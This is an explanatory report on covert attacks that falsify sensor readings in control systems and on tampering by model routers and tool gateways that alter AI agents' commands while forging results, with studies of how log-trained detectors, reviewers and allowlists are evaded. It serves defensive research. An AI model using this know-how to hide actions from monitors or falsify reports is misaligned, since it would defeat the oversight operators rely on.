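An attacker who has a model of the plant does not need recorded readings. The 2012 paper *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* classifies attacks by what the attacker knows about the system, which signals the attacker can read, and which the attacker can disrupt. A replay attack requires access to signals but hardly any knowledge of the system. In a covert attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the plant to calculate false readings that respond correctly to the controller's current commands.

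Smith (2011), in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems*, gave the original construction. The attacker adds a signal *μ* to the command, uses the model to calculate what *μ* will do to the readings, and subtracts exactly that. Write *P* for the plant's true response to commands, *Π* for the attacker's model of it, and *n* for noise and outside disturbances. The controller then receives

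*y* = *P*(*u* + *μ*) + *n* − *Πμ* = *Pu* + *n* + (*P* − *Π*)*μ*

If the model is exact, the last term is zero and the readings are the ones an untouched plant would have produced from the controller's commands. The attacker doesn't need to know how the controller works, and doesn't need to invent realistic noise because the real noise is still in the readings.

A watermark doesn't help here. It is part of *u*, so the plant responds to it. The attacker removes only the effect of their own addition, so the readings still contain the response to the watermark.

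In a simple example, a valve lets through exactly the flow it is commanded to. The example omits measurement noise to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. The controller's target is 10, and it adds a secret 0.3, so it sends a command of 10.3. The attacker adds 5. For the replay, the recording comes from a moment when the secret amount was −0.2.

| | Controller orders | Valve receives | Actual flow | Reported flow | Residual |
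| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 0 |
| Replay | 10.3 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 9.8 | −0.5 |
| Covert attack, exact model | 10.3 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 10.3 | 0 |
| Covert attack, model 10% too low | 10.3 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 10.8 | +0.5 |

The gateway in the backup example used the same method to arrive at "12 files deleted".

Smith demonstrated the attack in a simulation of two irrigation canals, whose controller positioned two sluice gates according to water levels some kilometres apart. The attacker aimed to keep the first canal 0.1 metres lower than the controller intended. The true level fell from 0.64 to 0.54 metres while the controller kept receiving readings close to 0.64. Later, the controller raised its target to 0.94 metres, and the true level settled at 0.84. The largest trace of the attack in the readings was a ten-minute deviation of 0.03 metres in the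 second canal, which Smith expected ordinary noise and small disturbances to hide.

A better statistical test wouldn't detect an attack that leaves the readings exactly as an untouched plant would have produced them. Any detector, including a program trained on years of the same logs, would produce the same output as it would have without the attack. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists six types of detector from the literature, which differ in how they add up or average the residual but all calculate their alarm from it. The paper states that if an attacker has full knowledge of the system and access to both the sensor and command channels, the attack is provably undetectable and the damage it can do has no upper bound in the model.

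Real attackers will have imperfect models, which leave a discrepancy of (*P* − *Π*)*μ*, as the last row of the table shows. This discrepancy grows with both the size of the attack and the error in the model, so an attacker with a rough model may still make a small change undetected. Smith argues that in practice the model's error need only stay within the margin of uncertainty that the controller's designers allowed for. A detector sensitive enough to find a smaller error could also raise false alarms because of the designers' own uncertainty about the plant.

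Attackers can improve their models of a plant by watching it. *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (2026) describes earlier work in which attackers estimated the plant's behaviour from signals in the control loop before they changed anything. If operators routinely adjust the plant's targets, the attacker can learn from its responses without sending any commands. A watermark may even make this easier, because it gives the attacker more responses to learn from.

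### HARVEY and the power grid test

Garcia and colleagues built malware called HARVEY that carried out this kind of attack on real equipment. It ran in a common industrial controller's firmware, the software layer between the control program and the controller's physical inputs and outputs. HARVEY replaced the control program's commands with harmful ones, simulated what the legitimate commands would have done, and reported the simulated readings.

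The researchers tested it on a laboratory power grid with three generators. The grid's frequency and voltage went outside their permitted limits, while the readings intended for operators showed it running safely. The researchers acknowledge that small disturbances in these readings might make an experienced operator suspicious. But similar disturbances occur in normal operation, and automatic monitoring has to tolerate them to avoid constant false alarms.

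Unlike Stuxnet's looped recording, a simulation can react to changes. If an operator at Natanz had tested the looped readings by changing a setting, the display would not have responded as it should. HARVEY could calculate a suitable response. To do this, the attacker must know the physics, although Garcia and colleagues note that a model of the affected part is enough. Someone who wants to damage one pipe may need to model only a pump and a sensor. Garcia and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had the model, so their study shows that the concealment is feasible but not how hard it would be to prepare.

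### Making the attacker's model wrong

Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that passively examining data can fail against an attacker who knows the system model and can use enough channels. They recommend that defenders act on the system to expose the attack. A covert attacker can leave a simple watermark intact, so the defender has to introduce something the attacker cannot model.

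One option is to add an auxiliary system to the plant, with its own sensors and constantly changing behaviour. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) connects this system to the main plant so that interference with the plant also affects the auxiliary readings. The attacker can still calculate convincing false readings for the main plant but doesn't know how the auxiliary system currently behaves.

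*Switching multiplicative watermark design against covert attacks* (Gallo, Anand and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the filters at the two ends of a sensor connection. In the valve example, suppose the sensor's filter doubles every reading and the controller's filter halves it. An attacker who doesn't know this subtracts 5 from the doubled reading of 30.6, and the controller receives 12.8 instead of the 10.3 the attacker intended. An attacker could eventually learn a fixed filter, so the defender changes the filters' settings over time. In the paper's simulations, these changes reduced the attacker's effect on performance.

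Recent work varies other parts of the system. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) proposes encoding the signals with codes that change over time. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) proposes varying the controller and the software that estimates the plant's state, which makes both harder for an attacker to identify.

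These defences are strongest against an attacker on the network. Malware in the controller, as in the HARVEY experiment, might be able to see the readings after the controller's filter has restored them, or copy the secret settings. Like the third meter on the pipe, the device that holds the secret has to be outside the attacker's control.

### Independent sensors and plausibility checks

A protected sensor can expose a covert attack if it measures something that the attacker's command changes. Its reading will include the effect of *μ*, which the attacker can't subtract. In the valve example, a second flow meter on a separate connection would show 15.3.

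However, the secure sensors have to be in the right place. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme* simulates the flight control system of a fighter aircraft with three sensors, two of which are secure. The attacker chooses a command whose effects don't appear in the two secure sensors, and falsifies the third sensor's readings to hide the effects there. Choosing such a command is the counterpart, in a running system, of choosing *c* so that *Hc* is zero for every protected meter. In another simulation, the sensor readings stay close to zero while the aircraft's true state becomes unstable.

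Engineers can look for such gaps in advance. Anand and colleagues describe a security index for each actuator, a device such as a valve or motor that carries out commands. The index is the smallest number of other components that an attacker would also have to control to misuse that actuator without changing the residual. Another protected sensor helps most where the index is low. But the index can change sharply with the plant's configuration, so a grid that was well protected may not be after part of it disconnects.

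Physical plausibility checks use general knowledge of the plant instead of an extra sensor. For example, water can't leave a closed pipe faster than it enters, and a large tank can't empty in a second. Such rules can catch a careless forgery, but a covert attacker generates false readings from a model of the plant that already satisfies them, so adding more physical checks on the same readings helps little.

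The checks are more useful where the readings are still true. Garcia and colleagues suggest placing a separate device on the wires between the controller and the plant, where it would receive the actual commands and sensor signals. It would check commands against the plant's safety requirements, and check whether commands and measurements are consistent with each other and with how the plant should be run. To find the malware itself, they also recommend verifying the controller's firmware at start-up or through a request from another machine.

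In the valve example, a device in that position would record a command of 15.3 and a flow of 15.3. These match, as do the records on the controller's side. If 15.3 is above the safe limit, the device can stop the command. If 15.3 is within the limit but wrong for the task, the device needs either an operating rule that excludes it or a trustworthy copy of the order for 10.3.

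## Do detectors trained on normal logs catch an attacker who imitates normal behaviour?

Nobody has equations for an AI agent like those control engineers can often write for a plant, so a detector would have to learn normal operation from past logs. Researchers have built log-trained detectors for computer programs and industrial plants and tested them against attacks that imitate normal behaviour. Most caught ordinary attacks at least some of the time, but many failed when the attacker's activity or readings resembled normal ones.

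### Learning the usual order of system calls

Programs use system calls, such as "open" or "read", to have the operating system do things they cannot do themselves, like opening a file or starting another program. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, proposed watching the order of these calls. They expected each program to make its calls in a few habitual orders, which an attacker who took over the program would disturb.

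Their software records which calls follow each call within a short distance. Suppose a program's normal run is

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

where mmap maps a file into memory and getrlimit asks for a resource limit. With a distance of three, the software builds this table:

| Call | Next call | Two calls later | Three calls later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
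| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |
| close | | | |

Suppose a new run has "open" in place of the second "mmap". Four of its pairs are missing from the table. For example, "open" never came three calls after another "open" in the normal run. The new run's eight calls contain 18 such pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

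Forrest and colleagues trained their software on sendmail, a mail program, using 112 test messages that produced over 1.5 million calls, which a table of about 1,500 entries could describe. With a window of 11 calls, a run of the file-transfer program ftp had a mismatch rate of 35% against sendmail's table, so the two programs were easy to tell apart. Attacks had much lower rates. Of the four they tried on sendmail and a printing program, three had rates between 1.7% and 5.3%, and the fourth had only 0.3%. A harmless fault, in which two mail accounts endlessly forwarded messages to each other, had a rate of 2.3%, so a threshold low enough to catch the fourth attack would also have flagged the fault.

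The table records that a program opened a file, but not which file. Forrest and colleagues left out the calls' arguments to find out how far a simple method could go, and they acknowledged that some intrusions might be visible only in the arguments. The backup attack would be one of them, since changing 90 to 9 doesn't change the order of the calls.

### An attack made of familiar sequences

In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) tested pH, a successor to this software that slows a program down as mismatches accumulate. They trained it on a file server handling hundreds of downloads over two days. Then they chose a published attack on that server, more or less at random, and confirmed that pH detected it.

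They then looked for a version of the attack containing only sequences that pH had learned as normal. They could not adapt the original attack, because three of its calls always caused a mismatch. But they found a variant that did similar harm, adding a hidden administrator account to the server, and it caused no mismatches, so pH would have missed it at any threshold. Finding the variant took a few hours once they had written the search software.

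pH did not record the arguments of system calls, which made imitating normal behaviour much easier. Opening a shared library to read it and opening the password file to change it appeared in its records as the same call, so an attacker could do something very unusual using only ordinary calls. Wagner and Soto knew of only one detector for host computers that considered arguments, and it covered few arguments. They advised designers to monitor arguments and error codes, and to keep the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, because an attacker can use anything in it.

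The experiment covered one attack, one server program and one detector. The researchers never ran the altered attack against a protected machine, but checked its sequence of calls with a stricter, related detector. The result shows that imitation can work, but it doesn't establish how often it would.

### Host monitors assume that the log is true

In Wagner and Soto's attack, the log would have been accurate, so the attacker had to do the harm with calls that pH accepted, which ruled out the original version of the attack. An intermediary that falsifies results has more freedom, because the agent's log need not contain the harmful action. *SoK* (2026), a survey of intrusion detection on host computers, also distinguishes imitation, which can leave the records accurate, from deleting or falsifying records, after which the log no longer reliably shows what the computer did.

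Many recent host detectors turn the log into a provenance graph, which connects each running program to the files and network addresses it used. The survey cites a study in which imitation evaded every graph-based detector tested without changing the attack's effect. However, *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) reports that imitation designed to fool detectors that evaluate large pieces of the graph mostly fails against those that evaluate single programs or events. This evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because the imitation was not designed to fool the second kind of detector.

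Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present SHIELD in *From Alerts to Intelligence*. It uses a large language model to investigate suspicious parts of a host's log, and they report that it is robust against imitation. Like earlier researchers, they explicitly assume that the logs "are not tampered", and they suggest tamper-evident logging to protect against attackers who could tamper with them. According to *SoK*, most papers on this type of detector mention attacks on the evidence only to treat them as out of scope.

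The assumption that the log is accurate is fairly reasonable on a host computer, where the operating system can record a call as it handles it. Tamper-evident logging then reveals later changes to the record, but it can't reveal that an entry was false when it was written. An AI agent's client logs the results it receives, so it would record a forged "12 files deleted" as received. A good score in host monitoring is therefore better evidence about detectors that read the executor's log than about those that read the agent's.

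### Learning what a plant's readings look like

Research on industrial plants is closer to the agent's problem, because the attacker in these studies falsifies the data that the detector reads. Much of it uses SWaT, a room-sized water-treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research. Its public dataset records 24 sensor readings and 27 actuator states every second, over seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers launched 36 attacks. According to *SRLR* (2025), the dataset has 495,000 training samples and about 450,000 test samples, and the plant is under attack in 12% of the test samples.

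Some detectors learn to predict each reading from recent ones. Others learn to reconstruct the current readings, usually with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to output the same values it receives. It trains only on normal data, so it should reproduce normal combinations of readings well and unusual ones badly. If *rᵢ* is a reading, *vᵢ* is the network's version of it, and there are *n* readings, the detector calculates

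*ε* = (1/*n*) Σ (*rᵢ* − *vᵢ*)²

The error *ε* is the average squared residual, with a trained network in place of the engineers' equations. The detector raises an alarm if *ε*, averaged over a short period, exceeds a threshold. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) studied a detector whose designers set the threshold so that 99.5% of the errors on normal training data fell below it.

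Whether a detector catches this kind of attacker depends largely on what it has learned about the readings. Suppose a pump is on half the time, and the flow is 10 litres per second when it is on and 0 when it is off. A detector that has learned only which values are common will accept "pump on, flow 0", because both values are common. One that has learned how flow depends on the pump will flag it. But an attacker who can falsify both values can log "pump off, flow 0" while the pump is running, and neither detector will flag that.

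Learned detectors miss many attacks even when nobody tries to hide them. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit in which rules learned from SWaT's data flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks. The missed attacks included some on parts of the plant without meters and some that made changes too small to distinguish from noise. A newer method, in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026), has a recall of 77% on SWaT.

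### False readings chosen to look normal

Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested four published detectors. They took data recorded during attacks and replaced the sensor readings with false ones that took no knowledge of the plant's physics to prepare. Some false readings held each sensor at its average value, and others replayed normal operation. One detector used SWaT data, another used data from a SWaT simulator, and the other two used BATADAL, a simulated water-distribution network with 43 readings. Recall in these studies is the share of moments under attack that the detector flags, not the share of whole sessions.

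| What the detector models | Data | Recall, no concealment | Recall, flat line | Recall, full replay | False positive rate, full replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical patterns of one sensor | SWaT | 63% | 6% | 7% | 11% |
| One sensor's next value | BATADAL | 28% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Rules linking sensors and actuators | BATADAL | 47% | 0.05% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Three sensors together, at two times | SWaT simulator | 100% | 100% | 0% | 4% |

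Under full replay, none of the detectors flagged moments under attack more often than normal ones, so their alarms were no use for detecting the attack. The theory of replay predicts much the same result for detectors based on equations.

The flat lines are the more surprising result, because a human operator could easily spot them. A real sensor in a working plant doesn't stay at its long-term average for hours. But a constant average value lies close to the centre of the patterns the first detector had learned, and the second detector predicted that a steady reading would remain steady. Many of the third detector's rules applied only when something in the plant changed, so a plant that appeared idle broke none of them.

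Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the detectors from their published descriptions, and could not reproduce the rule-based detector's original results on SWaT. Their figures for those two may therefore understate how well the original detectors work. But the weakness extends beyond these four detectors. *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (2022) examined six detectors and found them generally susceptible to concealment that required no knowledge of the plant or the detector.

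Neural-network detectors did no better against full replay. Erba and colleagues found that replay reduced an autoencoder's recall from 60% to 0% on BATADAL, and from 68% to 7% on WADI, a real water-distribution testbed. They also used a second neural network to generate false readings that resembled normal operation, which reduced recall to 14% on BATADAL and 31% on WADI. An attacker using this method would need recordings of normal data but no access to the detector. The method remained effective with only a twentieth of the recordings, about 16 hours for WADI.

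In a live test at the WADI testbed, the autoencoder detected four of five manipulations when the researchers left the readings unchanged, but it detected none when they falsified the readings.

### Relations that the attacker cannot reproduce

One detector in Erba and Tippenhauer's study withstood the flat lines completely. It examined three sensors together and compared their readings with those 100 time steps later. To find out why, the researchers retrained it with parts of this information missing. Without the later readings, a flat line at each sensor's median reduced its recall from 100% to 0%. With only one sensor, even when the later readings were included, every kind of false reading they tried had the same effect.

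A version of the detector trained only on normal data was just as robust as the original, which was also trained on examples of abnormal operation. Normal logs can therefore be enough to train a detector, if it models how readings depend on each other and change together over time.

Those relations help only if some of the readings are beyond the attacker's control. When Erba and Tippenhauer replayed one of the three sensors, recall was 96%, but it fell to 77% with two and to zero with all three. On BATADAL, the autoencoder raised more alarms under a partial replay than with no concealment, because the recorded readings contradicted the true ones. Replay helped the attacker only when it covered about 40 of the 43 readings. Erba, Murillo and colleagues saw similar effects on an emulated plant network with 39 readings (*On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems*).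 Replaying one reading during one attack lowered recall only from 86% to 85%, and replaying four during another raised it from 35% to 47%.

However, a detector that still receives some true readings can miss an attack. The rule-based detector's recall fell to about 1% when the attacker replayed 4 of 43 readings, so its rules evidently did not connect the other 39 closely enough to the false ones. A better-informed attacker can also choose false readings that satisfy the relations a detector has learned. On WADI, an attacker with full knowledge of the autoencoder reduced its recall from 68% to 12% by changing 4 of 82 readings. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes a similar result on SWaT, where an attacker had to control an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors to hide an attack from a predictive detector.

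In host monitoring, for example, the relation between a program and its usual activity is harder to imitate than normal activity in general. Adding normal activity to an attack can make it look more ordinary, and earlier work found several graph-based detectors highly vulnerable to this. *ProvAgent* (2026) describes a detector that learns what is normal for each program or other entity separately. Activity that would be normal for a different entity then makes an attack look more suspicious, and the detector's performance stayed stable in the same kind of test.

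Defenders can also benefit from a detector that the attacker doesn't know about. In *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a second program that had learned from past data could still detect attacks designed to evade a chi-square detector. The paper assumes that the attacker is unaware of the second program. Wagner and Soto argued instead that attackers would obtain a copy of any popular detector, which is the safer assumption for a product that many companies use.

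A gateway that handles all the messages between an agent and its tool server is like the attacker who can replay every sensor. The agent's log might still include data that bypasses the gateway, such as the server's free disk space, reported over a separate connection. A detector could learn how much space deleting 12 backups normally frees. Deleting 93 would free far more, and the gateway could not hide the difference.

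## How visible is tampering in tests on AI agents?

Three studies from 2026 tested tampering by model routers. The client runs the altered command itself, so the harmful command appears in the agent's log, where a detector can read it. Most of the checks that researchers tried still missed many of the changes.

### Tampering by routers on the open market

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from online marketplaces and collected 400 free ones from public communities. As Crosley describes, they ran a coding agent through each router in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do no harm. They executed every command that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. Nine routers (2.1%), one paid and eight free, injected malicious code.

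That count is probably too low for the routers they tested. Two of the nine tampered only under certain conditions, and other routers may have tampered under conditions that the tests never triggered. A router also counted only if it replaced a command or software package with one that the attacker controlled, so one that quietly weakened a line of code would not have been counted. But the sample came from a cheap resale market, and the rate may be very different for gateways that companies run themselves.

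Stealing credentials was more common than changing commands. Seventeen free routers used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. Copying a credential doesn't change any messages, so nothing in an agent's log could have revealed the theft. The researchers noticed it because they were monitoring the accounts. They caught the nine tampering routers similarly, by observing what the commands did in the sandbox.

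### Agents ran every altered command

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested whether anything stops a malicious command before it runs. They used four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each to run malicious code, write buggy code, steal private data and attack the project through its software dependencies.

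The agents worked on three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. In each run, a router replayed a recorded session and inserted one malicious call at a random point, so the researchers could attribute any change in behaviour to the insertion. Each setting had 1,200 runs, one for every combination of call and task. The researchers repeated the test at four levels of subtlety.

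The agents blocked none of the malicious calls at any level. They ran with automatic approval, and their clients had no original command to compare with the one they received, so this reflects the absence of a check more than bad judgement by the agents. Automatic approval is also realistic. Liu and colleagues set up decoy routers that attracted other people's traffic, and according to Crosley, 401 of the 440 Codex sessions they observed used it.

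Stricter settings made no difference. Claude Code has a plan mode in which the agent is supposed to read files but not change anything. As Fu and colleagues explain, that restriction is an instruction to the model, so it has no effect on a call that a router inserts after the model has responded. Some of the agents can also review risky commands automatically, but this failed too because the review requests went through the same router. The pressure controllers at Natanz were likewise a second safeguard that the attacker could reach.

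The study left out settings in which a person approves each command, so it doesn't show whether people would notice the tampering. Anyone who looked only at the outcome would have had little reason to suspect it. With four models behind Claude Code, the share of tasks completed fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, and sessions grew by an average of 0.3 to 2.1 turns.

Tampering was sometimes much easier to see in the log. In one run, an agent investigating a bug in SQLFluff, a tool that checks database code, downloaded a script from the internet and ran it. The command had nothing to do with the bug. A detector trained on whole traces might catch an unrelated command like that, even if the final result looked normal.

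### Checks on individual commands

An allowlist is the simplest safeguard a client can add. Liu and colleagues tested a policy gate that blocks shell commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. Crosley reports that the gate blocked all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly blocked 1.0% of 1,000 normal commands. In a separate test, an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time.

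Fu and colleagues tested a similar whitelist on Claude Code, and it blocked only 31% to 44% of malicious calls. Differences in the samples probably explain most of the gap between this result and the first test's. The first test's 1,000 samples were all untrusted downloads or packages, which are what the gate checks for. In a quarter of Fu and colleagues' samples, the malicious call wrote buggy code, which may not mention any domain or package that a list could reject.

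Liu and colleagues also tried anomaly screening, which scores each command by features such as risky shell patterns. The screening used a model trained on benign behaviour, according to VPN Central's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data*, so it was a small detector trained on logs that considered one command at a time. It flagged 89.0% of plain injections. At the same false positive rate of 6.7%, according to Crosley, it flagged only 50.0% of attacks that substituted a malicious package and 50.9% of those that occurred only under certain conditions. When the researchers held false positives to 1%, it caught almost none of the substituted packages. These samples were also synthetic, so the rates may not apply to real traffic.

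The third measure was an append-only log, which helps an owner work out after an incident which sessions went through a bad router. It can't stop or flag anything and, like a tamper-evident log on a host computer, it can't show that a command was altered before it was logged.

A separate AI model can judge a command by its likely effects instead of checking it against a fixed list. Fu and colleagues gave four models a summary of the task and the recent tool calls, and asked them to review each pending call. Unlike the agents' built-in reviewers, these models had a direct connection that bypassed the router.

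| Safeguard | Malicious calls blocked, crudest level | Malicious calls blocked, subtlest level | Legitimate calls among all those blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whitelist | 34.9% | 30.8% | 30–44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 39.8% | 21–26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 39.1% | 9–14% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 44.4% | 41–53% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 50.8% | 15–20% |

The direct connection mattered, since the built-in reviewers blocked nothing. Even so, the best reviewer missed about half of the subtlest attacks. The last column shows the share of blocked calls that were legitimate, not the false positive rate, which would divide by the number of legitimate calls. At two of the four levels, more than half of the calls Kimi blocked were legitimate.

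Calls to the tool that edits existing files never triggered a review, so a malicious change to a line of existing code would have gone through unexamined. Because that tool accounted for 49 of the 400 samples, no reviewer could have blocked more than 88% of them.

### Weakened code that passes its tests

Luo and colleagues studied changes of that kind. Of 18 bug reports they took about Django, a framework for building websites, 12 were suitable for the experiment. Five models worked on each of the 12, giving 60 instances. A router changed one edit in the model's response so that the code still did its job but contained a security weakness, such as a way to bypass a login.

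Every task had public tests, which a developer would normally run, and a security check hidden from the developer. The researchers repeated the experiment on 100 problems per model from APPS, a collection of programming exercises.

| | Django: passed public tests | Django: failed hidden check | APPS: passed public tests | APPS: passing solutions that failed hidden check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
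| No attack | 58.1% | 10.5% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Prompt injection | 47.7% | 21.6% | 50.6% | 16.6% |
| Router changed one edit | 51.7% | 69.0% | 62.4% | 99.7% |

Luo and colleagues call the outcome "False-Green Verification", after the green tick that marks a passing test. The test results were accurate, because the public tests measured whether the code worked, and it did. An attacker doesn't need to forge results if the tests don't measure what the attacker changed.

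The 99.7% figure is about 311 of 312 passing solutions. The router weakened 72.6% of all 500 attempts. That share is lower mainly because about a quarter of the attempts produced no solution.

According to the paper's introduction, the hidden check was defeated in 69.0% of Django cases "with public tests still passing", but only 51.7% of the tampered patches passed those tests. If both rates cover the same instances, between 21% and 52% of the patches passed the public tests and failed the hidden check. The sample is also small, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.6% to 77.4%. The 69.0% rate probably covers slightly fewer than 60 instances, since no whole number out of 60 gives that percentage. It would match 40 of the 58 tampered Django patches that the researchers used in a later test.

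A team that tracked how often its patches passed would struggle to notice the attack. The pass rate on Django fell by 6.4 percentage points, and the team would need roughly 950 patches made through the router and 950 made without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large with an ordinary statistical test.

Luo and colleagues rate four things a developer might inspect as identical in honest and tampered runs: the public tests, the agent's own verification, the execution trace and the diff, which lists the changed lines. That is too pessimistic about the diff, because it shows the altered line. In a trial with Claude Code, one changed line removed Django's protection against cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. With all five models, the unit tests passed and the agent reported a verified fix. But a reviewer who knew Django's rules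 for handling untrusted text could have seen the mistake in the diff. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how often reviewers would catch it.

Tampering was more visible outside coding. On AgentDojo, which tests agents on tasks such as banking and travel booking, the router's attack succeeded in 72.5% of cases but preserved only 50.3% of the agents' performance on the user's own task. Users might notice that many failures. Prompt injection preserved only 11.4%.

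Luo and colleagues also tested four defences against prompt injection on AgentDojo, using Claude Opus 4.6. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to between 46% and 53%. One defence, CaMeL, did better until the researchers adapted the attack to it. The agent completed only 38% to 72% of its tasks with the defences, compared with 87% when there was no attack or defence.

### What a later analysis can find

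Luo and colleagues write that this kind of tampering "cannot be caught after the fact". Their tests of content detectors, which look for suspicious content in the code or command itself, mostly support this claim. They ran several detectors on 353 tampered APPS solutions and the 58 Django patches, allowing a 5% false positive rate. The best was a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable. It caught 30% of the APPS solutions and five of the Django patches (9%), while flagging patches at random at the 5% rate would catch about three.

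A classifier built to recognise prompt injection caught 2% of the tampering on APPS and 9% on Django, and a set of policy rules caught none. The altered code was valid and plausible, and these detectors had no way to check whether it was what the model had written. Luo and colleagues propose a signing scheme, sign-c, that would let the client check this.

However, a statistical test did much better. It checks whether a set of responses could plausibly have come from the same source as a set known to come from the model. The researchers set it to flag honest responses 5% of the time. It flagged 90.0% of runs in which the router had changed the request, and 54.2% of the better-disguised runs in which it had changed the response. If the test works as designed, even the lower figure is about eleven times the rate for honest runs. The paper's statement that tampered responses are "statistically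 indistinguishable" from honest ones is therefore wrong for this test.

A test like this is unreliable for flagging single sessions. If tampering affected one session in 1,000, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. The test is more useful for judging a router over many sessions. In 20 runs, a router that never tampered should trigger it about once, and one that tampered every time would trigger it about 11 times. A router that tampered only occasionally would be much harder to detect. A positive result also wouldn't identify the altered command, so the owner would have to investigate further.

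Another clue is the number of tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. The disguise roughly doubled the token count on each altered turn, so Luo and colleagues suggest comparing counts. Response times are less revealing, because 74% of the added delay was within the normal variation of honest traffic. The researchers also say that a monitor examining the edits could flag some of them, but only after tuning for each code repository.

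An accident in July was visible in customers' bills but not in their results. Two versions of LiteLLM, an open-source model router, moved some instructions to a different part of the requests that Claude Code sent through Amazon's Bedrock service, according to its incident reports (LiteLLM, 2026). The answers were still correct and no request failed, but the change prevented the provider from reusing work it had already done on earlier parts of a session. For the customers who reported the problem, daily spending rose to two or three times its usual level.

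For six days, a gateway rewrote messages while every result looked normal. The only symptoms were changes in the bill and in the rate at which the provider reused earlier work. Nobody was attacking these customers, and the change didn't alter any commands.

### Compromised gateway software

An honest company can also end up running a malicious gateway if someone tampers with the software. This happened to LiteLLM twice in 2026. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes. The malicious code collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent them to a domain LiteLLM did not own. Customers who used the official packaged version of the gateway were not affected.

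Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the incident to a wider campaign that began when attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its release process. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts the number of affected software pipelines at 434,000.

LiteLLM's report on the March incident describes only credential theft, and Luo and colleagues explicitly distinguish the incident from the response tampering they study. The attackers could have changed commands, because both malicious versions included code in the gateway's server file. Some accounts do present the incident as an example of command tampering. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* uses it to illustrate how routers can modify tool calls, and says the malicious code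 had access to every request and response.

The second compromise was more serious in one respect, because checking where the software came from would not have revealed the malware. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. It stole credentials and loaded tools for running code remotely. The attackers could have used those tools to do almost anything on an affected machine, including altering commands, but LiteLLM does not report that they did.

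The lack of reported tampering is weak evidence that none occurred. After the March incident, LiteLLM told affected users to replace their credentials, search for a malicious file and check which versions they had installed. None of those steps would reveal whether the gateway had changed a command while the malicious version was running.

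## Can a detector trained on an agent's logs catch a changed command?

In the router tests, the client's log contained the altered command, but a tool gateway changes a command after the client has logged it, so the client's log would contain only the original. Whether training a detector can help therefore depends first on whether its logs record the command after the change.

In the backup example, the gateway changes the limit from 90 days to 9 and the reported count from 93 files to 12. A detector could read the log from either side of the gateway, or both.

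| What the detector reads | Untampered session | Tampered session | What tampering changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's log | 90 days, 12 deleted | 90 days, 12 deleted | Nothing |
| Executor's log | 90 days, 12 deleted | 9 days, 93 deleted | The command and its true result |
| Both logs | The entries match | The entries differ | Whether the logs agree |

A detector that reads only the agent's log receives the same text whether or not the gateway tampered with the command, as long as the gateway keeps falsifying results. At the next clean-up, twelve days later, the server will hold 21 backups, none older than 90 days, so nothing will be deleted and the gateway must again report 12 deletions. Otherwise the log will contain a zero that a detector could flag, but the backups will already be lost.

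The executor's log contains the harmful command, so a detector can find it if an order for nine days is unusual. A program with both logs can detect the change without training by checking whether the two entries match.

### The most that training can achieve

Suppose that an untampered session produces a log *x* with probability *P*(*x*), and a tampered session produces it with probability *Q*(*x*). Whatever its design, a detector with a fixed threshold amounts to a set *A* of logs that it flags. Its recall is *Q*(*A*) and its false positive rate is *P*(*A*), so

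recall − false positive rate = *Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*) ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

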